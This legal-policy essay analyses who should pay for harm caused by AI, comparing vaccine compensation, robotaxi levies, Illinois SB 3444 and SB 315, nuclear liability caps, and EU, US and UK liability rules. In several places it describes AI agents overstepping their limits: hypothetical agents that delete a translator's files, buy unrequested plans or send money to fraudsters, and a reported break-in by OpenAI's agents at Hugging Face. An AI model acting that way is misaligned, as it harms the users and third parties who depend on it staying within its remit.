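That is a good reason for the state to contribute, but not for developers to contribute nothing. Under the vaccine programme, a tax on vaccines pays for the injuries. If general taxation paid for harm caused by AI, developers would have less reason to prevent it. Tran also leaves open whether the fund should supplement lawsuits or replace them. Victims would be no worse off than they are now if it supplemented lawsuits, but they could lose most of a valuable claim if it replaced them.

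In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie proposes a no-fault programme, modelled on the vaccine one, for patients who are injured by AI systems but cannot show that a doctor or company breached a duty. Sie argues that injury law exists so that people can hold those who wronged them to account. In this view, nobody has wronged a patient who cannot show a breach, and making companies pay anyway would distort the law.

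Sie's theory supports the compensation fund better than it supports the liability shield. A patient harmed by a developer's carelessness has been wronged, and on this theory should be able to hold the developer to account. The vaccine model would make that patient go to the fund first and would bar some claims altogether.

Legal scholars had earlier made similar proposals for driverless cars. In 2019 Tracy Pearl recommended a federal fund for people hurt in driverless-car crashes, drawing partly on the vaccine programme. The same year, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that manufacturers of highly automated cars fund compensation for crash injuries, which victims could receive without proving a defect. Their plan would also have replaced most lawsuits.

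Congress had evidence in 1986 that lawsuits were driving vaccine manufacturers out of the market. AI developers have not shown comparable evidence, and OpenAI began rolling out its Dots agents while it was defending dozens of suits. Small makers of medical software may be more vulnerable, which would be a reason to start a compensation program with them.

### How closely AI products resemble vaccines

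The vaccine programme depends on features of vaccines that some AI products share and others lack.

| | Vaccines | Robotaxis | Diagnostic software | Chatbots and agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of injury | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Provable causation | Often | Usually | Harder, since patients are already ill | Often disputed |
| Benefit to non-users | Large | Real if the cars are safer | Limited | Varies widely |
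| Regulator approves the product | Yes | Some states issue permits | Often | No |
| Unit for a levy | Dose | Mile | Scan or test | None that suits every use |

An injury table works only if officials can list the injuries in advance. The current vaccine table lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine. A list for robotaxis would be easy to write because they injure people in the same ways as other cars. A list for AI agents would be harder. An agent might delete a company's records, send money to a fraudster or book a dangerous hotel, and next year's agents will be able to do things nobody has yet thought to list.

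Chatbots also make it difficult to presume causation from timing. A vaccination happens on a known day, so researchers can check whether an illness is unusually common in the following weeks, but people may use a chatbot every day for years. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If one in five had used a chatbot in the previous month, a rule that presumed causation from recent use would cover 9,800 deaths a year, even if chatbots had caused none of them. Awards of $250,000 each would total $2.45 billion a year. Without the presumption, families would still have to prove causation case by case, as the Raines must now, but they would no longer have to prove fault.

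A robotaxi's sensors usually record what it hit and when. Crashes involving several vehicles would still cause disputes, and the developer would have to hand over the data. With diagnostic software, a patient must show that an earlier or different diagnosis would have changed the outcome, which is often uncertain when the disease was already advanced.

Vaccines are unusual in that their public benefit depends on other people taking them. Robotaxis are partly similar, since Waymo's cars injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have. Diagnostic software mainly helps the patient being diagnosed. Many uses of AI benefit society, but makers of other useful products, such as ladders and kitchen knives, still pay for injuries caused by defects.

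*Bruesewitz* left judgments about vaccine design largely to federal regulators. The FDA reviews clinical trials before it approves a vaccine. It also reviews many AI medical devices, but most need only be similar enough to a device already on the market, which is a weaker test. No federal agency has to approve a chatbot before release or certify that a driverless car drives safely enough. Developers also update their software far more often than manufacturers change vaccines, so approval of one version might be little evidence that the next is safe.

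A levy also requires a unit to charge for. Doses, miles and scans are easy to count, and the risk is roughly similar from one dose, mile or scan to the next. A user may ask a chatbot for a recipe or for help with a psychotic delusion, and a flat charge per message would be the same for both despite the difference in risk. Collecting any charge would be difficult when people download a model for free and run it on their own computers.

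Robotaxis fit the vaccine model best, followed by diagnostic software that a regulator has reviewed. General chatbots and agents fit it poorly, even though many of the recent suits involve them.

### A levy per robotaxi mile

The levy per mile equals injuries per mile multiplied by the average award, plus the cost of handling claims. Suppose that robotaxis in one state drive 100 million miles a year and injure 20 people who qualify for compensation. Suppose also that the average award is $138,000 and that lawyers cost another 45 cents for every dollar awarded, as in the vaccine programme in fiscal 2025. Leaving out administration, the calculation is:

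- Awards: 20 × $138,000 = $2.76 million
- Lawyers: 45% of $2.76 million = $1.24 million
- Total: $4.00 million
- Levy: $4.00 million ÷ 100 million miles = 4 cents per mile

A five-mile ride would cost 20 cents more. The assumed award may be too low, because many vaccine awards are for shoulder injuries and a car can do much worse damage. The levy changes considerably with both assumptions:

| Injuries per 100 million miles | Average award of $138,000 | Average award of $500,000 |
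|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 cents | 5.8 cents |
| 20 | 4.0 cents | 14.5 cents |
| 100 | 20.0 cents | 72.5 cents |

The lowest rate is close to the rate of injury claims in the Waymo and Swiss Re study. At the highest rate and award, the levy would add about $3.63 to a five-mile ride. One brain injury that required $10 million of lifelong care would more than triple the $4 million annual cost in the first example, so the fund would need reserves or reinsurance.

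If a levy of a few cents per mile can cover every injury, a developer could probably afford insurance against lawsuits too. A low levy therefore shows that the fund is affordable but weakens the argument that developers need protection from lawsuits.

A flat levy would also make safer companies subsidise more dangerous ones. Suppose two developers each drive 50 million of those miles, and one injures five people while the other injures 15. Each pays $2 million, but the first developer's injuries cost the fund $1 million and the second's cost it $3 million. The levy should instead rise with a company's injury record, and the fund should be able to recover its payouts from a company that was negligent or sold a defective system, much as car insurers can in Britain.

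## The Illinois bill to shield AI developers from suits over catastrophic harm

The vaccine programme limits lawsuits but pays injured people from a fund. In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, filed Senate Bill 3444 (SB 3444), which would have blocked most suits against developers over the largest AI disasters without creating a fund for the victims. The bill was an initiative of OpenAI, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026).

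### Which models and which disasters

The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers "frontier" models, defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

The bill would have protected developers from liability for "critical harm", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through its own conduct, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. An agent that shut down a hospital network on its own might qualify. An agent that made a bad enough mistake while running a chemical plant might also qualify, because the bill includes crimes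 of negligence.

Liability caps usually protect a company only after it has paid some amount. SB 3444 required no such payment, so a developer could have owed damages for 99 casualties but nothing for 100. A developer sued over 90 known casualties would have had a reason to prove that its model had caused ten more.

### The two conditions

First, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, whereas negligence includes missing a risk that a careful company would have noticed. The bill would therefore have excused developers that were merely careless.

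Second, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it until the model's release. The protocol had to give a "high-level summary" of matters such as how the company tests for catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft. It also had to explain "whether and how" outsiders would assess the risks, so a company could have qualified by writing that they would not. At release, the developer had to publish a report summarising the test results. The bill set no minimum standard for the tests, and it let the developer redact trade secrets and proprietary information.

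Several exceptions weakened this condition further. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with another state's similar safety law was also enough. California had passed such a law, SB 53, in 2025, so a developer that already obeyed it could probably have claimed immunity in Illinois without doing anything new.

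### A careless release and 150 deaths

Suppose a developer tests a new model to see whether it will help people make biological weapons. The company follows its published protocol, but the protocol covers only questions in English, and a competent company would have tested other languages. Nobody notices the gap. After the release, a man gets the help he wants in another language and kills 150 people in Chicago. Each family's losses come to $3 million.

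Without the bill, the families could sue for negligence. They would have to prove that careful testing would have revealed the problem and that the model's answers made a real difference to the attack. The developer would probably argue, as OpenAI does about the Florida State University shooting, that it had no duty to prevent a stranger's crime. If the families won, the developer could owe them up to $450 million, reduced by any share of the fault that the jury assigned to the killer.

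Under the bill, the families would need to prove more than negligence. They would need evidence of recklessness, such as an email in which an engineer warned about the gap and a manager ignored it. Without it, they could sue only the killer, who is unlikely to be able to pay $450 million.

| Deaths | Families' losses | Most a negligent developer owes without the bill | With the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
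| 99 | $297 million | $297 million | $297 million |
| 100 | $300 million | $300 million | $0 |
| 150 | $450 million | $450 million | $0 |

The bill would also have reduced developers' financial incentive to test. If a $5 million test would reduce the chance of this attack from 2 percent to zero, it would save the developer an average of $9 million in damages, so the test would be worth its cost. Under SB 3444, the test would save nothing in damages, though the developer would still have its reputation to consider.

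The shield might not have applied to harm in other states. Courts decide which state's law applies partly by where the harm occurred, so if the attack had started an outbreak that reached Indiana, families there might have been able to sue under Indiana law.

### Support and opposition

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while still letting people and businesses use them, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. The company also hoped state laws would shape a national framework. At the April hearing, Jarrett Catlin of the industry group TechNet warned that a patchwork of state laws is hard for smaller companies to follow. That is a fair argument for common rules on testing and reporting, but states can agree on those without excusing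 anyone from liability.

A better argument for some kind of shield would justify a high liability cap backed by insurance, but SB 3444 would have excused even a company that could easily pay. A disaster could produce claims larger than everything a developer owns, and beyond that point further liability cannot make the company more careful because it has nothing left to lose. The prospect of such claims might also frighten off investors.

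Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, since developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and smaller disasters. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may have welcomed the chance to criticise it, but the bill would also have limited Anthropic's own liability.

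It supported Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3261, which would have required large developers and chatbot companies to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. Frontier developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury. Munis reports that developers would also have been liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

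Legal experts harshly criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on a company's state of mind. A firm that blasts rock with dynamite, for example, usually pays for the damage even if it was careful. SB 3444 would instead have required more than ordinary negligence for liability, even though the activity could kill hundreds. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called near-total protection in exchange for such a weak requirement "pretty indefensible".

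Other bills in the same legislature would have made suits easier. Edly-Allen's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) provided for product liability suits over defective design and inadequate warnings. Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican, proposed making companies liable when a chatbot's incorrect or dangerous information causes physical or financial harm.

### OpenAI's reversal and how the bills ended

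In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes her explanation that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been "silent on the provision" about liability. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, later called its blanket support for the bill an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

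It is hard to accept that OpenAI supported SB 3444 only for its safety rules. The shield was the bill's first operative provision, and the publication requirements were only conditions for getting it. A developer that published nothing would have lost its immunity but faced no fine. Without the shield, companies would have had almost no reason to comply. OpenAI did change its position, though, and it also endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315.

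SB 3444 never received a committee vote. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). SB 3261 did not become law under its own number, but Transformer describes SB 315 as a later version of it. SB 315 kept the focus on catastrophic risks but dropped the child protection plan.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). At the signing, he warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

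The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, now called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework from 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and the money goes to a state fund.

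The Act gives injured people no new right to sue, but its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so the families in the Chicago example could still claim their $450 million. An auditor might not have prevented those deaths, because auditors check whether the developer complied with the Act and its own framework, and this developer had faithfully followed a bad plan. The families could challenge the plan itself in a negligence suit.

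### Whether publishing a risk means that others accept it

The people whose claims SB 3444 would have removed had no contract with the developer. Two things could have substituted for their agreement: a vote by their elected representatives and documents anyone could read.

Illinois legislators never voted on SB 3444, though a vote for it would have been a legitimate decision even if it was a bad one. When they passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, they kept existing legal claims intact.

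Publication is a much weaker substitute. Assumption of risk would not apply, because a Chicago resident who has never visited a developer's website does not know about its protocol, and even reading every page would not enable them to avoid an attack by a stranger. Similarly, a company's public notice that its dam might burst would not mean that the people living downstream had agreed to be flooded.

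The documents might also be least informative about the worst dangers. A developer has good reason to withhold details of how its model could help someone make a weapon, because publishing them could help an attacker. The public would then see that the company had tested for biological risks and judged the result acceptable, but could not check that judgment.

Disclosure is still useful. Researchers can compare companies' methods, journalists can report broken promises, and officials can decide whether to act. It can also help injured people in court, because a company that has described a danger in writing cannot easily claim it was unforeseeable. Under SB 3444, the same document would have helped the company escape a negligence claim. Treating it as evidence that the public had accepted the risk would be liability laundering.

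### What workers got in 1917

Legislatures took away rights to sue long before AI, but they usually gave something in exchange. In the early twentieth century, injured American workers had to prove that their employer was negligent, and they could still lose if they had been careless themselves, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if they had supposedly accepted the job's dangers. New York replaced this system for hazardous work with compulsory compensation. Employers had to pay for accidental injuries at work regardless of fault, and most workers lost the right to sue them.

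Jacob White, a night watchman for the New York Central Railroad, died at work in 1914, and his widow claimed compensation under the new law. The railroad argued that the law was unconstitutional because it made employers pay without fault and deprived workers of their right to full damages. In *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917), the US Supreme Court upheld the law. It reasoned that workers might recover less when their employer was negligent, but they would receive moderate compensation even when it was not, and would not have to prove fault.

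Suppose an injury cost a worker $3,000, and one injured worker in five could recover that amount in a lawsuit. The average recovery would be $600 before legal fees. A scheme that paid every injured worker $1,500 would give the successful litigant less but leave the group much better off. SB 3444 offered no such trade. It would have taken away victims' claims against negligent developers without giving anything to victims of accidents that were nobody's fault.

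The Court relied on the benefits that the law provided, not on a claim that each worker had agreed to the exchange. It left open whether a state could abolish the old rules without a "reasonably just substitute". The decision therefore doesn't establish that SB 3444, which offered no such substitute, would have been unconstitutional.

### How nuclear operators pay for a disaster

Nuclear power is a closer comparison because the harm could be enormous and the victims would mostly be bystanders. In the 1950s, insurers offered at most $60 million of cover for a reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors when one accident could ruin them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's total liability for an accident but guarantees a large amount of money for compensation.

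The money now comes in two layers:

- **The operator's own insurance.** Each large nuclear plant carries $500 million of liability cover.
- **Payments from the whole industry.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owner of every large reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus as much as 5 percent for legal costs. That makes roughly $166 million each, or $15.8 billion across 95 reactors.

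The total is about $16.3 billion. The owners pay the second layer after an accident, in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting all of it would take more than six years. The companies owe nothing above the total, and Congress must decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

After a sufficiently serious release of radiation, operators must also give up several defences, including the argument that they were not at fault, which makes claims easier to win. The insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, an amount well within the first layer.

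Residents near two planned plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap, then $560 million. A lower court agreed that it was unfair to make the victims of a large accident bear losses above the cap. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It found that the Act provided a reasonably just substitute for ordinary lawsuits, because it assured victims of a fund, removed defences and committed Congress to act if the fund ran out. The Court also observed that an unlimited right to sue is worth little against a company that cannot pay. It did not decide whether the Constitution requires such a substitute.

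The bargain's weakness is that an American accident comparable to Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster could exceed the $16.3 billion cap and leave victims dependent on Congress. Compensation for Fukushima has reached several times that amount. The cap also subsidizes reactor owners, because they do not have to insure against the worst outcomes.

Even so, Price-Anderson protects the public far better than SB 3444 would have. The first layer alone would cover the $450 million of losses in the Chicago example. The second gives reactor owners a reason to watch one another, since a careless operator anywhere in the country could cost all of them money. AI developers might also watch one another if they had to share the costs of a disaster.

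Fewer companies build frontier models than own reactors, so each developer would have to contribute more. Six developers would need to pledge about $2.6 billion each to match the nuclear industry's second layer. That is a lot of money, but Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Pricing the first layer would be harder, because there is no history of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their cost.

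### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, had proposed a federal shield of a different kind in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use AI to serve clients. In exchange, the developer would have to publish technical documents about the model, tell professionals about its known limits and failures, and keep this information up to date. The shield would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct.

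Publication makes more sense in medicine because doctors can act on the documents. A radiologist who reads that a system often misses small tumours can examine the scan again. Patients can also still sue a careless doctor, who is usually insured, whereas under SB 3444 a victim's family might have been able to sue only the terrorist who caused the harm.

But a patient harmed by a developer's negligence can still go uncompensated. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to discover that its software misses tumours in patients with breast implants. The published documents do not mention the problem, and a radiologist reasonably relies on the software. The radiologist was not negligent, and the developer was negligent but not reckless. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the patient could recover nothing from either, even though the developer's carelessness delayed the diagnosis. A no-fault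 fund like the one for vaccines could compensate such patients, but the RISE Act would not create one.

| | What injured people lose | What they get | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Most suits against their employer | Payment regardless of fault | The employer or its insurer |
| Price-Anderson | Claims above about $16.3 billion | A guaranteed fund and fewer defences to overcome | Owners of all large reactors |
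| SB 3444 | Negligence claims over critical harm | Published safety documents | Nobody, unless another defendant is liable |
| RISE Act | Some claims against the developer | Better-informed professionals | A negligent professional or the insurer |

### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. SB 3444 itself would have stopped applying once federal rules for frontier models overlapped with it. Developers would also have lost its liability shield, unless Congress had provided another.

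In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law, including that states should not be able to penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This would clearly rule out fines, but it may not rule out compensation for victims. If Congress chose wording broad enough to include compensation, the families in the Chicago example could lose their claim because a criminal had used the model, even if the developer had been reckless. SB 3444 would not have excused recklessness.

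A federal law can also end lawsuits without mentioning them. Charles Riegel was badly injured when a catheter burst during a heart procedure. Federal law barred states from imposing their own safety "requirements" on medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that such requirements included the duties juries enforce in negligence suits, so federal approval of the catheter's design defeated the family's main claims. Congress had set up no fund for such patients. A law that barred states from imposing requirements on AI developers could have a similar effect, even if its sponsors talked only about avoiding different rules in each state.

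Congress could reduce this danger by including a clause like the one in SB 315 that preserves existing rights and remedies, though that might not be enough on its own. Federal car safety law has long preserved common law claims, yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag because it conflicted with a federal decision to let carmakers choose among safety devices. A federal AI law would also need to specify that a developer can follow every federal rule and still be liable for negligence.

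## Laws that bar contracts from removing liability

Even if a statute preserves people's right to sue, a company's terms of service may still take it away. American courts refuse to enforce some of these terms, but they decide case by case. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, sets a general rule that no contract can limit or exclude what a manufacturer owes under it to a person harmed by a defective product. From 9 December 2026, software and AI count as products.

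### What changes in December 2026

A 1985 European Union directive already barred contracts from removing liability for defective products, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) keeps the ban and lists software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, state that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. The developer counts as the manufacturer and is liable for defects even if it was careful. A free chatbot is covered if a company supplies it commercially, but open-source software that people develop and share outside any business is not.

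According to the recitals, information is not a product, which leaves some doubt about chatbots. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not liable under the old directive for mistakenly advising readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is also information. An injured user could reply that the software itself produced the advice, so the defect is in the product. Courts have not settled this. This doubt does not apply when an agent deletes files or a robot hits someone.

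The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one, so the EU corrected it in May. A chatbot launched earlier stays under the old directive until its developer modifies it substantially. An update can count as a substantial modification, but courts will have to decide which updates do.

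The 27 member states must also each write the directive into their own law by 9 December, and several look likely to be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany passed its law in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it will apply to apps, cloud services and AI from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had published a draft but still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

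People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an injured person in a country that missed the deadline would have to persuade a judge to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

### An agent deletes a translator's files

Suppose a freelance translator in Munich subscribes to a new AI agent in 2027 and asks it to free up space on a laptop. The agent deletes the family photographs and a half-finished translation for a client. It also buys a €2,000 storage plan that the translator did not want.

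| Loss | Amount | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the photographs | €1,500 | Yes |
| Redoing the client's translation | €3,000 | No, because the files were for work |
| The storage plan | €2,000 | No, because only money was lost |

The translator can therefore claim €1,500 of the €6,500 under the directive. The old rules made the owner bear the first €500 of property damage, but the new ones have no such threshold. If the translator had a free backup of the photographs, the translator would probably have nothing to claim.

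The directive is stricter about professional use for data than for objects. If the agent had ruined the laptop, the directive would cover it as long as the translator sometimes used it privately. But the directive excludes any file the translator also used for work, even a family photograph on a business website. The European Union says the reason is the risk of too many lawsuits.

The exclusion of purely financial loss matters more for agents because companies increasingly let them spend money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's position that customers bear losses caused by an AI agent, but the directive would not change that position. The translator could still sue under contract law for the other €5,000, and a separate EU law voids unfair terms in consumer contracts. But someone using an agent for paid work may not count as a consumer.

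Companies often write different terms for European users. If this one had kept the clauses common in American terms, they would affect the €1,500 claim as follows:

| Clause | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Liability cap of $100 | None |
| Use "at your sole risk" | None |
| One-year deadline | Probably none, since the directive allows three years from when the user knew, or should have known, whom to sue and why |
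| Arbitration | The directive does not address it, but the law on unfair consumer terms may void it |
| Duty to supervise the agent | May help the company show that the user was careless |

A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. The company might argue that the translator was at fault for giving the agent access to the whole disk and approving the deletion without looking. A clause requiring supervision cannot defeat the claim by itself, but it could support that argument, much as Tesla used George McGee's acceptance of responsibility. The recitals limit this defence by treating some misuse as foreseeable, including lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. Under the recitals, a company also cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

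### How the translator proves the claim

The translator still has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The European Union makes this easier to prove in several steps:

1. The translator presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the instruction and a record of what disappeared.
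2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
4. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the loss if the loss is typical of such defects.
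5. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the translator needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The translator does not have to explain how the AI works, which its own developers often cannot do.

DIHK, Germany's national chamber of commerce, objected to the disclosure rules in its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It argued that they contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and that companies would need elaborate documentation to guard against speculative demands for evidence. It also wanted better protection for trade secrets. The directive partly meets these concerns by limiting disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and by letting judges keep secrets confidential. Some extra paperwork is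 probably unavoidable, because without disclosure the company would hold nearly all the evidence.

The recitals also address Matthias's responsibility gap by keeping a manufacturer liable when it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. This might protect a developer whose model failed in a way no researcher had foreseen, but it should not protect one that knew its agents sometimes deleted the wrong files, even if it could not predict when. Countries can limit the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Germany keeps it for most products.

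### A robot injures a visitor

Suppose the translator buys a household robot, and a faulty software update makes it swing an arm into a visitor, who loses €40,000 in medical costs and wages. The visitor accepted no terms, and the directive gives bystanders the same claim as buyers. The manufacturer cannot argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because the manufacturer controlled the update. Compensation can also cover medically recognised psychological harm.

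If the translator had carelessly left the robot running in a crowded kitchen, the manufacturer would still owe the visitor the full €40,000, but could try to recover part of it from the translator under national law. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the Key Largo victims the whole $129 million in compensation instead of $42.57 million, and would have borne the risk that McGee could not pay his share.

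An indemnity in the robot's terms is harder to deal with. The directive bars contracts from limiting liability "in relation to the injured person". The injured person here is the visitor, whose claim would remain intact, so the directive does not clearly forbid the translator's promise to reimburse the manufacturer. The law on unfair terms might forbid it, but it would be safer to bar companies from making consumers reimburse them for damages owed for the companies' own defects.

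People may also be unable to collect compensation if the manufacturer is bankrupt. The directive lets governments set up schemes to pay them, but does not require it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. It might have helped job applicants whom a hiring system had unlawfully rejected, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

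Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes a growing debate about who is responsible when a system causes harm before its commercial release.

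In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not use the Product Liability Directive, because it compensates only individuals. Even an individual would have no claim against a manufacturer that had neither put the system on the market nor into service.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That is a reasonable argument against more safety rules, especially since parts of the Act are not yet in force, but it is less convincing about compensation, because fines under the Act do not go to the people an AI system has harmed.

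### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025 by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would go further than the EU in some ways. It would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI, including financial and reputational harm. An American translator could therefore seek compensation for the client's files and the storage plan as well as the photographs. Design claims would usually require proof that a safer design was available.

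Title II would make terms unenforceable if they waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. A $100 cap on a serious injury would surely fail, but a cap of several million dollars might survive. The clause on forums seems aimed at compulsory arbitration. States struggle to ban arbitration clauses because a federal law protects them, but Congress can make an exception. The Supreme Court expects Congress to do so clearly, and the bill does not mention arbitration by name, so its sponsors should add the word.

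The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Durbin is retiring from the Senate at the same time, so someone else would have to lead the Democratic side of a new attempt.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. It does not regulate contract terms. If an agent deleted a Californian's photographs, its developer could not use that defence, but the user would still have to establish a valid claim. The developer could also still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, blame someone else or rely on its liability cap. AB 316 would not bar any of OpenAI's main arguments in the Raine case.

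The law also applies to users, so someone whose agent deletes a neighbour's files from a shared drive cannot avoid liability by blaming the agent. This is fair when the user was careless, but less fair when the developer made the mistake.

### Britain's ban on excluding liability for injury

Section 65 of the UK Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops a business from using a consumer contract or notice to exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. Consumers also do not accept a risk merely by agreeing to, or knowing about, a clause that tries to exclude liability for negligence. A robotaxi company therefore could not escape a claim for careless maintenance by having passengers tick a box accepting the danger of death.

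The protection is narrower than the EU's because an injured person must prove negligence. It also does not cover deleted photographs, but other parts of the Act let consumers claim when digital content damages their files because the supplier was careless. A clause excluding that claim is valid only if it is fair.

Northern Ireland must implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to *Transposition Time*, an update from the law firm CMS. Someone injured by defective software in Belfast could then claim without proving negligence, while someone with the same injury in Liverpool might have to prove it.

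| Law | Status | What it stops | Deleted work files |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Applies to products launched after 8 December 2026 | Any contract limit on its claims for injury and for damage to property or private data | Not covered |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill in the US Senate | Waivers, limits on where to sue, and unreasonable caps | Covered as harm |
| AB 316 | In force in California | The defence that the AI acted autonomously | A liability cap may still apply |
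| Section 65 | In force in the UK | Contract limits on liability for death or injury from negligence | Other rules apply |

### The case for letting people give up their claims

The most principled objection to these bans is freedom of contract. Adults can take up mountaineering or invest their savings in a start-up, so it seems odd to stop them from accepting a robot's risks in exchange for a lower price. If one robot in 2,000 injures its owner each year and the average loss is €100,000, the expected cost is €50 per robot per year. A careful owner who lives alone might take that risk for a €50 discount.

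Compulsory protection can also be unfair to poorer buyers. A surgeon who misses six months of work can claim far more in lost income than a pensioner. Both pay the same price for the robot, so the pensioner is partly paying for the surgeon's protection.

These are good arguments, but other people may be paying for part of the discount. In much of Europe, public health insurance pays for treatment and can then recover the cost from whoever was liable. If €60,000 of the average €100,000 loss is medical treatment, a release between the owner and the manufacturer that also defeated the insurer's claim would shift €30 of the €50 annual cost to the insurer.

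The other difficulty is that buyers rarely know how often a product fails. A company with dangerous robots could offer the same discount as one with safe robots, and many buyers would not notice the difference in safety.

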